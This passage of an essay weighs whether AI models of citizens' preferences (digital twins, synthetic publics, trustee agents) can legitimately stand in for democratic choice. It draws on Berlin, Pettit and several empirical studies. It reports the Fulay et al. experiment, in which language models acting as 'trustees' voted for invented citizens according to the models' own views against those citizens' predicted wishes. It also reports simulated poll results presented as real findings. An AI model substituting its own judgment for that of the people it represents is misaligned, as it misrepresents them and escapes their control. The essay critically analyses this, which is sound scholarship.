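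Narita could reply that elections are also a poor measure, because they happen rarely and give people only a few options. According to nishio's notes on the book (2023), he would make elections one of many sources of data on public opinion instead of the only one, so that an error in one source need not decide the result. This helps if the sources have different errors. Location records, searches and online purchases all miss a pensioner who has no smartphone, so combining them would still leave her out.

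### Hidalgo's agent for every citizen

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective decisions, proposed "augmented democracy" in a 2018 talk. He argued that democracy suffers from a lack of "cognitive bandwidth" rather than a lack of communication, according to a transcript on digitalcast.jp. Nobody has time to read every bill, so each citizen would have a digital twin, a software model of that person that would read the bills and predict how he or she would vote.

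In Hidalgo's *A bold idea to replace politicians*, citizens train their twins themselves, using data such as their reading habits or psychological test results. They choose the algorithm from an open market, so no single company or ministry controls all the twins. They can leave the twin on autopilot or tell it to ask them before each decision. This protects citizens better than Narita's scheme, because Nadia would know what her twin had done and could overrule it.

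In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) defends a similar plan but thinks its greatest difficulty is political. Somebody powerful would have to build the system and then hand power over to it, but people who work hard to gain power rarely want to give it up. Lavi also worries that false information could mislead the agents as well as their owners.

### Asking people and summarising the answers

Other AI tools begin by asking people what they think. The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, takes written opinions from a group and drafts a statement that all its members might accept. Members can criticise the draft before the machine writes the next version. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) reports that participants in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Polis, which Taiwan has used, lets people submit short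 comments and vote on one another's, then shows which groups agree on what.

In Japan, the software engineer Takahiro Anno built a political party, Team Mirai, around such tools. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports that he practised what he calls "broad listening" when he ran as an independent, and that an AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions from voters in a 17-day livestream. Team Mirai did well in the 2026 lower house election. According to Tech Policy Press' *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, Gikai (named after the Japanese word for parliament) and Marumie, which makes political finances easier to see.

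Audrey Tang, who served in Taiwan's cabinet for more than seven years, compares a good tool of this kind to a hearing aid and a bad one to a filter. Tang's best example, which involves no AI, is Taiwan's distribution of face masks in 2020. The government tried to make it fair by ensuring that everyone lived about the same distance from a supply. The opposition looked at the published data and pointed out that ten kilometres could take ten minutes in the city but mean a three-hour wait for a bus in the country. The government adopted a new method within three days. The distance data had been accurate, but it took people who knew about rural buses to see that distance was the wrong measure.

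To take up less of people's time, Low and colleagues built a public website where an AI agent interviews its user once and then joins debates while the user is away. The user can correct anything the agent has said. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

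### Use by governments and companies

A synthetic public goes further than any of these tools because it replaces a survey of real people with simulated respondents, usually run on a language model like those behind chatbots. Public experiments with AI representatives have often been closer to publicity than to government. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) lists several, including ION, which Romania's government presented as an adviser that would gather citizens' opinions online. Unlike a synthetic public, ION was meant to collect what real people had written. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate called AI Mayor won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

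Companies already sell simulated respondents. Peng, Gui and colleagues say in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) that practitioners are rushing to use digital twins in social science and policy research, and mention one start-up that raised $100 million. A ministry could therefore buy a synthetic public, but it would need to know how far to trust the answers.

### Predicting choices in Brazil

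An experiment in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, first published in 2024 with Hidalgo as a co-author, tests the idea behind augmented democracy. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, visitors to a website saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals.

The researchers fine-tuned six existing language models, training them further on the choices of half the participants. Each training example described a participant by traits such as age, sex, education, location and political views. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. Llama 2 was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

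The researchers compared the models' predictions with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the bundle rule can't predict, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty.

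In this test, the models would make the same prediction for two people with the same traits who were shown the same pair of proposals, so the results do not mean that the models had learned each individual's particular wishes. The bundle rule is also a weak baseline, because it ignores that some proposals are popular with nearly everyone. A model could score well mostly by learning which proposals those are.

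### How predictions can improve a small sample

The researchers also tested whether predictions help estimate what the whole group wants. For each proposal, they calculated a win rate, the share of its paired comparisons that it won.

Win rates from a sample of 5% of the participants accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Such a sample has about 13 people, who made about 33 choices each, so each of the 67 proposals would appear about 13 times. A few unusual people could easily move a proposal's win rate by ten percentage points or more.

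The researchers fine-tuned models on this small sample, then used them to predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants from those participants' traits. Adding these predictions to the real answers raised the figure from about 30% to about 75%. This can work because a language model also uses the wording of the proposals. If the 13 people liked two proposals about clinics, the model may predict support for a third clinic proposal that few of them saw. When the starting sample was a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, because the real answers were already a fairly good guide.

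The result is useful to a pollster with little money, but the "full group" was 267 volunteers, not the Brazilian population. The measure is also based on correlation, which shows whether the estimates rise and fall with the true win rates. Estimates running only from 45% to 55% could correlate perfectly with true rates running from 20% to 80%, yet make every proposal look almost equally popular.

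### Simulated citizens in three countries

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) found much weaker results in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They took real choices between policies made by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, and had language models make the same choices in their place. The models were publicly downloadable versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. The prompt usually gave only each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale.

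In the main Chilean tests, the models made the same choice as the person they were simulating 51% to 57% of the time, little better than chance. They did so 65% to 69% of the time in France and 57% to 64% in Brazil. On some of the Chilean choices, the researchers also tested a simple rule that always picked whichever of the two proposals had been more popular in earlier choices. The rule was right 68% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% for the language models on the same choices.

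Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then used the choices to place real and simulated people on a map of preferences. The simulated people were bunched together, with only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real ones. Even at 10.5%, a typical simulated citizen was about a third as far from the centre as a typical real one.

The answers also depended on details that should not matter. When the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, 12% to 31% of the models' choices changed. In another test, they told one model which end of the political scale was left and which was right, and 28% of its choices in Chile changed. Without this information, the model had got the Chilean divide largely backwards, giving the simulated left many of the preferences of the real right. With it, the model got the direction right, but agreement with individuals rose by only about four percentage points, and the simulated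 Chileans became even more alike.

Simulated citizens can also seem more partisan than real ones. The researchers could tell whether real Chileans were on the left or the right 67% of the time from their choices and background. For one model's simulated Chileans, the figure was 93%, although that model agreed with the real people on only 52% of choices. The prompt had included each person's political position, and the simulated choices followed it more consistently than the real ones did.

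### Why the two studies differ

The largest difference between the two studies is probably fine-tuning. Gudiño-Rosero's models were fine-tuned on thousands of choices by similar people, so they could learn what Brazilians on that website liked. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia gave their models no such examples. The popularity rule that beat their models in Chile did use examples, which makes the comparison slightly unfair but supports the same explanation. On what seem to be the same 67 Brazilian proposals, the fine-tuned models were right 69% to 77% of the time and the others 57% to 64%.

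The more recent models scored lower, so newer models do not seem to explain the difference. Without fine-tuning, however, the older models in the thesis always chose whichever proposal came first, which made them useless.

The tasks differed too. The Brazilian proposals came from two rival candidates, so a participant's politics helped predict their preferences. The Chilean proposals came from the country's 2019 political agenda, which a model might know less about. The Brazilian groups also differed in size, and the models in the two studies received different facts about each person. So the figures do not show exactly how much fine-tuning improves accuracy.

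### Twins with 500 answers

More personal information might solve the problem. Peng and colleagues built digital twins of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and much else. They then gave the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes in all.

The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. On a scale from 1 to 7, this means a twin's answer differed from the real person's by about 1.5 points on average. The same model was off by about 1.6 points when it was given no information about the person, and random answers were off by about 2.2. Giving the model only 14 basic facts, such as age and income, worked almost exactly as well as giving it all 500 of the person's answers.

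The extra answers did help the twins rank people. If one person answers 2 and another answers 4, a model that knows only their age and income might predict 3 for both. Their twins might predict 3 and 5, which is just as far off but correctly places the second person higher. But the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20, and it was lower for political questions. The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

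Some errors were systematic. The twins' answers showed more trust than those of the people they represented, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms that screen job applicants. A government that relied on them could overestimate support for a health tax, or for replacing officials with software.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. Peng and colleagues describe a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. It reported 85% accuracy on a large social survey, measured against how consistently people repeated their own answers. That adjustment is reasonable, since people's own changes of mind limit how well anyone can predict their answers. But Peng and colleagues could not check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered, and they tested their own twins on new material.

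### Polls without respondents

A government may care less about each individual's view than about how many people support a policy. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to estimate this. They used 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology.

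Researchers usually ask a model the same question 20 times, each time telling it to answer as a member of a group. They can instead ask it what percentage of the group would give each answer. This direct question was more accurate in 77% of cases and cost much less. The role-played answers were far too similar, probably because a model asked 20 times for a moderate white woman's view tends to give the most typical answer each time. Some of the missing variety therefore comes from how researchers use a model, and a better method can restore it.

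Asking models for percentages does not always work. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined daily predictions that models made during the 2024 American election. All nine versions that gave usable answers overestimated how many people had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models predicted well above 80%. Internet access did not reliably help. Errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. The questions were very simple, so a more careful method might have done better, but averaging the nine models would not have removed the error about Harris because they all erred in the same direction.

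### How a correct average can hide a minority

Suppose 20 of the invented city's 100 citizens start work before eight and have no bus. Of these, 19 oppose the road charge, as do 43 of the other 80, for a total of 62. A model without data on the buses might predict that 12 of the early workers and 50 of the others are opposed. Its total would also be 62, but the ministers would not learn that the charge has almost no support among the people it would hurt most.

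Measures of individual accuracy can also hide minorities. If the ministers predicted that every citizen opposes the charge, they would be right about 62 people and wrong about the other 38. The popularity rule in Chile likewise predicts the same choice for everyone who sees a given pair of proposals. It beat the language models even though it is always wrong about people who prefer the less popular proposal.

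The models are less accurate for some groups than for others. Gudiño-Rosero's models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than non-graduates', even after the researchers balanced the numbers in the training data. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. A synthetic public would therefore be more likely to misrepresent poorer people, who may already find it harder to be heard.

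Checking accuracy for each group separately helps only with groups that somebody has thought of. Gong and colleagues divided race into white and non-white, which they admit is very coarse. A survey of real people can reveal an unexpected group if it has space for comments, where someone who starts work early can write that there is no bus at that hour.

### What better models could change

None of these accuracy studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Peng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4.1 and found no improvement when they tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. That is a reason not to assume that each new model will predict people better, but it is weak evidence about models that came later. Developers can probably fix faults such as sensitivity to the order of the options or confusion about which end of a scale means "left".

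Some errors come from missing information. If a prompt gives only age, sex and political position, even the most capable model can't tell apart two 40-year-old women who both place themselves in the centre. A government that wanted enough information to distinguish between all its citizens would have to collect a great deal of personal data. People also answer inconsistently. Peng and colleagues cite a test in which digital twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, which implies that people scored only about 82% when they answered the same questions twice.

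All these scores compare predictions with people's actual wishes, as shown by what they said or chose. A government that claims to know what citizens would want if they were better informed is predicting idealised wishes instead. Nadia's twin may not answer as she would after learning more facts, even though the twins answered factual questions correctly where people made mistakes. This is especially so if the twin's answers also show more trust in strangers and less objection to taxes than hers.

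To test a prediction that 58 of the 100 citizens would back the road charge after reading the evidence, the city would have to write it down, give everyone the evidence and ask them again. It would then have everyone's answer and no longer need the model. A country of 50 million could run the same test on a random sample of 1,000, and repeat it for each new kind of question before relying on the model's predictions about everyone else.

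## Do AI models of preferences revive the claim Berlin attacked?

Suppose a model of the invented city's 100 citizens has passed every accuracy test that anyone could set. The ministers still want the road charge that 62 citizens oppose. They could use the model to estimate:

1. what each citizen would answer if asked about the charge today
2. what each citizen would answer after learning the facts and thinking them over
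3. whether the charge would serve each citizen's interests

An accurate prediction of citizens' current answers would show 62 of them against the charge, so it would not help ministers who want to override those answers. To claim that the people really want the charge, the ministers would have to rely on the model's estimates of citizens' informed answers or of their interests.

### What it takes to check the model

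The city can check a prediction of today's answers by asking people, and a prediction of informed answers by informing people before asking them. But it has to decide beforehand what counts as informed. A citizen who has read ten pages about children's lungs may answer differently from one who has also spent a morning with the cleaner who would lose an hour's wages a day. Even if the model predicted both answers correctly, the ministers would still have to choose which one to call informed.

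No survey can show whether the charge serves people's interests. After a year, the city could measure fumes and journey times and ask drivers whether they are glad it was introduced. But people can be glad of something that harmed them, and somebody still has to decide how much cleaner air is worth to a driver who would rather have kept the money. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that data on people's preferences should inform policy, but similarly warns of a "tyranny of big data" if governments confuse what people prefer with what is right.

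### Reporting a prediction as a choice

Suppose the model predicts that 58 of the 100 citizens would back the charge after reading the evidence. If the ministers report exactly that, Berlin's objection does not apply. If they announce that 58 citizens want the charge, they attribute an answer to at least 20 of the 62 objectors that those people have not given. Berlin called this impersonation, and the ministers would be just as wrong to say that people must want the charge because the model rates it as good for them.

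A more accurate model does not help. A friend may correctly predict that a couple will marry, but they are not married until they go through with it. Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all applies even if we know for certain what the parties would have signed.

People easily lose track of the difference. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, the American news company Axios cited "findings" from Aaru, an AI start-up, about public trust in doctors and nurses. It turned out that Aaru had produced them with computer simulations and had surveyed no real people.

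Sometimes a prediction is the best anyone can do. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, discuss a proposal to use population data to predict, when a patient is too ill to say, which treatment he would choose. As in Dworkin's transfusion example, the doctors have to act before the patient can answer, whereas the ministers can wait for citizens to answer.

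A model has one advantage over earlier claims to know the people's true will, because its predictions can be tested. Robespierre could explain away any result of a vote on the king's sentence. If ministers publish a prediction of 58 informed supporters, a vote can show that the prediction was wrong, provided they let the citizens read the evidence first.

### Models that vote for people's own good

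*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models that mirror people's views with models meant to serve people's long-term interests. It calls the first delegates and the second trustees, after the two views of a representative's job.

The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 varied Americans, each with a short biography. Four models then voted on their behalf: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well off each person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote, and chose the vote with the higher total.

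In one version, the models gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers varied how much the later periods counted. Suppose a model scores the road charge for Nadia at 30 in the first period, while she is getting used to paying, and at 70 in each of the other five. It scores having no charge at 60 in all six. If every period counts equally, the charge wins by 380 to 360. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the charge loses by about 98 to 118. So whoever sets the weights can decide how the model votes for her without changing any of its scores.

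Experts largely agree on some of the policies, such as cutting carbon emissions and keeping fluoride in drinking water. Other policies, such as those on immigration and the minimum wage, are disputed. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning any voter.

On the disputed policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted more in line with the models' own views. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own view 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%.

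Most of the change came from people the models predicted would disagree with them. Among invented Republicans, agreement with the models' own positions on disputed policies rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while among Democrats it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000. The models often judged that Republicans and poorer people would be better off with the opposite of what they would vote for.

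That might sometimes be true. A person on a low income may well gain from universal healthcare even if he votes against it. But nobody can tell from this experiment, because the people do not exist and the same models produced both their votes and their welfare scores.

Trustees also moved towards the experts' view on policies where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to almost 100%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of trustees, and it may be one. However, all four models already agreed with the experts on all these policies, so the same drift towards a model's own view would have produced the same result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed policies on which a model and the experts disagree.

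These models are now old, and newer ones may be less biased. But the larger of each company's two models showed the bigger difference between delegate and trustee on disputed policies, so greater ability did not remove the problem here. Burke's voters also knew he was using his own judgment, and they made it impossible for him to win again. If a ministry reported the trustees' votes as the people's true will, it would be presenting the output of a company's software as the opinions of citizens who disagree with it.

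### Using predictions as evidence

Ministers can use a model without claiming that it represents anyone. In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish between using AI to learn about people's preferences and using it as part of the decision procedure. They defend using it as a source of evidence. Policymakers could use it to look for likely objections to a policy before proposing it, or to check their own beliefs about whether people will accept it.

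In the city, the model might predict that nearly everyone who starts work before eight will oppose the charge. The ministers could then talk to these workers, and would learn that there is no bus at that hour. If the ministers had assumed that the charge was popular, they would learn otherwise from a prediction of 62 opponents before spending any money on cameras. Both uses require only predictions about groups, so nobody has to build a model of Nadia in particular.

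Citizens may also benefit from such predictions. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* argues that detailed AI forecasts of elections could be good for democracy. It answers the objections that these forecasts would invade privacy, discourage independent judgment, encourage tactical voting and invite manipulation. If voters can see the forecasts too, ministers lose the advantage of being the only people who know what everyone else thinks.

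Lim and Savulescu also think predictions can help policymakers justify their proposals, which is a riskier use of them. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn that leaders might use AI summaries of public opinion to "post-rationalize" their platforms, by deciding first and looking for public support afterwards. Ministers who had already decided on the charge could try different definitions of "informed" until the model predicted a majority, then publish only that prediction.

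But Lim and Savulescu's proposal can survive this objection if the ministers commit themselves before running the model, by publishing the question, the evidence that citizens would see and the result that would make them drop the charge. A prediction of 58 supporters would then be some evidence that citizens would support the charge, because a prediction of 40 would have counted against it. That would be a reason to put the charge to a vote, but it would not replace the vote.

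### Is there a collective will to predict?

Revel and Pénigaud make the deeper objection that a people has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. If they are right, even a perfect model of every citizen would not give the ministers a collective will to report.

One of their arguments comes from the mathematics of voting. In their example, seven voters rank three options. Let the options be no road charge, a small charge and a large one:

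| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No charge | Small charge | Large charge |
| 2 | Small charge | Large charge | No charge |
| 1 | Large charge | Small charge | No charge |

If the city counts only first choices, having no charge wins with four votes out of seven. If it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the small charge wins by nine points to eight. Even if a model predicted all seven rankings perfectly, the ministers would still have to choose how to count them.

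This is less of a problem when there are only two options. If the only question is whether to have the charge, 62 votes beat 38 by any method that treats citizens equally. But somebody had to reduce the matter to that question, and ministers who can choose both the options and the counting method have a lot of influence over what the people appear to want.

Revel and Pénigaud also argue that people's preferences depend on how one asks. A secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure, can give a different result from an open one, which makes them answerable to their neighbours. A model might predict both results, but that would not show which one is the people's real will.

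They conclude that AI summaries of opinion should be like compasses, which help a people find its way without prescribing a route. They are hopeful about tools that help citizens reflect and see where they agree. They worry more about a government that claims to match the people's wishes perfectly than about one that fails to match them, because people who oppose a government making that claim seem to be resisting a will that is also their own.

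This is close to the democratic reading of Rousseau. On the transcendent reading, the common interest exists whether or not anybody votes. The model would then have to identify that interest, and predicting people's answers does not do that.

### What voting does besides choosing

Suppose the city has settled on a question and a way of counting, and each citizen's digital twin would vote exactly as that citizen would have. The result would be the same as in a real vote. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) still oppose letting such software decide, although they grant that it might represent people more faithfully than many politicians do.

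One of their reasons is that people accept defeat more readily when they can see that the procedure was fair. Almost anyone can understand a count of hands, but if a language model produces the result, the losing side cannot inspect how it did so or be sure that nobody interfered. This objection is strongest when a single model combines everyone's views. Much of it would disappear if each citizen had a twin and could check and correct its vote before an open count, but the checking would use up much of the time the twin saved.

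Lazar and Manuali also object that a twin trained on people's past opinions treats them as fixed. In a real campaign, a parent who supports the charge might meet the cleaner who cannot afford it. They might come to see each other's point and agree on an exemption for people who start work before the buses run. The model's designers could try to simulate that conversation, but the parent and the cleaner would still be strangers, with no more reason than before to accept a compromise. The cleaner would also have no allies to help her try again next year.

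A defender of digital twins could answer that most citizens never have such conversations. Many do not vote, and those who do may spend only ten minutes on it. That is fair, but it is also a reason to make taking part easier. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* takes an example from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who studied American democracy in the 1830s. He thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them because they taught citizens to take responsibility. If a program predicted every verdict perfectly, juries would not be needed to decide cases, but citizens would learn nothing from the program.

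Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, asks whether democracy would still be worth having if an AI governed better. He imagines an "algocrat", a machine that rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good, and consults people's preferences only when it finds them relevant. Someone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept this ruler if it produced better ones. Lechterman thinks social equality may not give us a reason to reject it either, since the machine would not live among us as a privileged class. The remaining argument for democracy is that people would feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency, even if the laws served them well.

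Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might trade it for a large reduction in injustice. He cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. If the citizens of the city voted to let a model set road charges, they would have given actual consent, which they could withdraw at the next vote. The ministers would not need to claim that the model's output was what the people truly wanted.

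Tallent (2025) is more concerned with what happens before anyone tries to measure opinion. *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI* argues that AI controlled by a few large companies can erode the general will itself by moving public debate onto private platforms, individualising what people do and weakening their capacity to will anything, alone or together. A model could perfectly predict the opinions of 100 citizens who have each seen different news and never discussed the charge with one another, but these would be 100 private opinions, which is at most Rousseau's will of all. Tallent recommends educating people about AI, setting up platforms for public participation and giving citizens a say in how society uses the technology.

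### Letting real people do the thinking

Claims about informed opinion are older than language models. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider an issue. The organisers survey a random sample of the population. The participants then study the issue, discuss it in small groups, hear competing arguments and answer the same questions again.

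Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result is also hypothetical. It shows what the public might think under better conditions, and nobody can attribute it to the millions of people who did not take part. If 500 people deliberate about a national road charge and 290 end up in favour, the government cannot say that 58% of the country has chosen the charge.

But 290 real people have changed their minds or kept their views, and they can explain why. They can also do things a prediction leaves out, such as doubting the official briefing or asking why there is no early bus. Participants in a deliberative poll find out for themselves what persuades them, while a predicted change of mind may depend on assumptions made by the software's developers or found in its training texts.

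The organisers still have a good deal of power, because they choose the options and prepare the evidence. A government could abuse this, just as it could abuse its choice of what to tell a model. The participants can at least complain afterwards that the briefing was one-sided, and journalists can interview them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that a future AI, far more capable than people, should act on their idealised wishes. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". As Fulay and colleagues summarise it, the AI would be guided by what people would value if they knew more, reasoned better and could think for longer.

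Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He would presumably want to be given box B. This resembles Mill's damaged bridge, since the man would agree as soon as he looked inside. But Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolation could go so much further that a person's present self could not understand the result. Bosanquet had said much the same of the real will, but still trusted institutions to express it.

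Yudkowsky was more cautious and wanted the AI to act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agreed, which is why he called the volition "coherent". He thought it should be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about. He also meant the proposal as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace, not as a permanent form of government.

The proposal avoids Berlin's accusation of impersonation as long as nobody describes the extrapolated wishes as choices people have already made. Its defenders still need another argument for acting on those wishes without asking people. That question might never arise for the road charge. If the model predicts that fully informed citizens would split 58 to 42, their idealised wishes do not agree, and an AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule would have little reason to impose the charge.

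## Does a benevolent ruler who follows an accurate model leave people free?

A ruler can also use a model of citizens' preferences without overriding anyone. Suppose a hereditary prince governs the invented city. For each question, he uses his model to predict what most of the 100 citizens want now, not what they would want if they were wiser, and does it. The model correctly predicts that 62 oppose the road charge, so he doesn't introduce it. Over several years he decides 100 questions this way, and on 95 of them he does what most citizens wanted.

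Few elected governments could match that record. Berlin's objection to rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves does not apply either, because the prince accepts people's wishes as they are.

### The kindly master

The republican theory of freedom, which Philip Pettit has done the most to develop, starts from an old Roman example. A slave has a kind master who never interferes with him, so the slave spends his days as he likes. By Berlin's definition, he has a good deal of negative liberty. Republicans deny that he is free, because he does what he likes only with his master's permission. Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will.

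Pettit calls this kind of freedom non-domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices and she does not control that power, even if he never uses it. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading her about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns to predict his master's moods. He gets better at pleasing him and suffers less interference every year, but it would be odd to say he is becoming freer. In the city, the ruler predicts his subjects. This may also improve their lives, but he has as much power over them as before.

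In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. By this definition the prince's power is arbitrary, because nothing forces him to use his model, even though it tracks their ideas very well. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit asks instead whether citizens share equally in controlling those in power, and he calls dominating power "uncontrolled" rather than "arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the new word as a clearer statement of the same view.

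Interference that a person controls does not dominate her. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she begs for it at midnight and he refuses, he is interfering on terms she set. If he had taken the key because he thought she drank too much, he would be dominating her, even if he returned it at the same notice.

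### Who can correct the five errors?

Suppose one of the prince's five errors was to close the public baths on Sundays. A woman who used to swim there knows she wants them open, but nobody has counted how many people agree with her, so she can't tell whether the model was wrong or she is in the minority. If she complains, the prince may hold a survey and reopen the baths because he is kind, but she would be asking him for a favour.

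Only the prince can change the model or switch it off, even if the citizens would rather decide things for themselves. He can tell his programmers to leave some citizens out of the data, and if the model's accuracy falls from 95 questions in 100 to 80, he decides whether anyone finds out. If 90 of the citizens want elections, an accurate model will predict that, and the prince will have to choose between following it and keeping his power.

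The ruler may one day want something the citizens don't want. Suppose he wants to build a palace garden on the common pasture, and the model predicts that 88 citizens would object. Nothing prevents him from building it, so they keep their pasture only if he lets them.

A defender of the prince could rightly say that the citizens' wishes shape his policies. If the objectors to the road charge changed their minds tonight, the model's prediction would change and he would introduce the charge. That is more influence than most despots' subjects can hope for. But the citizens' wishes have this effect only as long as the prince wants them to. Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that control in Pettit's sense has to survive a change of mind by whoever is being controlled.

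An elected council might do what most citizens want on only 80 questions out of 100, because of party bargains and incompetence. But the citizens could replace the councillors, whether the councillors liked it or not, and have the other 20 decisions reversed. On Pettit's view they would be freer under the council, even though they would get their way less often. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about the American colonies, which Britain governed lightly. He said that if Britain had the power to make the colonists pay one penny, it could also make them pay their last.

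Pettit proposes two tests for whether people have enough protection. People pass the eyeball test if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The prince's subjects may pass this test among themselves if his courts are fair, but they have good reason to defer to him.

Under the tough-luck test for government decisions, a citizen who finds a new prison behind her house should have reason to think that this was just bad luck, and not a sign that the authorities were hostile to her. When the prince decides against Nadia, she can't tell whether the model made a mistake, which might seem like bad luck of this kind, whether most citizens disagreed with her, or whether he ignored the model's prediction because she had annoyed him. Pettit thinks a system passes the test only if citizens share equally in controlling it, which gives the losers some assurance that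 nobody has rigged it against them.

### If interference is very unlikely

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think negative liberty can already explain what is wrong with living under a master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their argument, a person's freedom depends partly on how likely other people are to stop her, and partly on which actions she can combine. Under a touchy prince, a baker might be able to publish a rude poem about him or keep her shop, but not both. If the prince is reliably kind, she can do both, so Carter and Kramer would say that his subjects are largely free.

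How free the citizens are then depends on how long the prince's kindness is likely to last. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that he loses interest in the model, or dies and leaves the city to an heir who ignores it. His way of governing has only about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. So Carter and Kramer also have good reason to want a constitution that binds the prince. They disagree with Pettit mainly about why the citizens need one.

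Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner reply that people are free only if interference with impunity is impossible, not just improbable. A master may become less likely to interfere because his character improves or because he loses some of his power, and republicans think only the loss of power makes his slaves freer. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) accepts that people should also worry about how likely interference is, but he thinks they have a separate reason to object to being in someone's power, however small the risk.

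It is less clear how much this separate reason matters when there is no risk. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, considers a perfectly good God who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could overthrow. By Pettit's definition such a God would dominate everyone, yet many people want God to exist, including some nonbelievers. Luck uses the comparison to suggest that living under a friendly, super-intelligent AI might not be so bad.

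This is a good objection to treating domination as an overriding evil. But God's goodness is certain only because it follows from Luck's definition of God. The prince's subjects have to judge his goodness from what he has done so far, and they cannot remove him if they are wrong.

People also want more than non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community whose rules regulate every detail of life but are never arbitrary. Most people would not want to live there, and some might reasonably prefer to live under the prince.

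### Can citizens check a ruler without dominating one another?

Simpson argues that even if the citizens force the prince to accept elections, they still won't be free in Pettit's sense, because a people strong enough to control a government is also strong enough to overpower any individual citizen.

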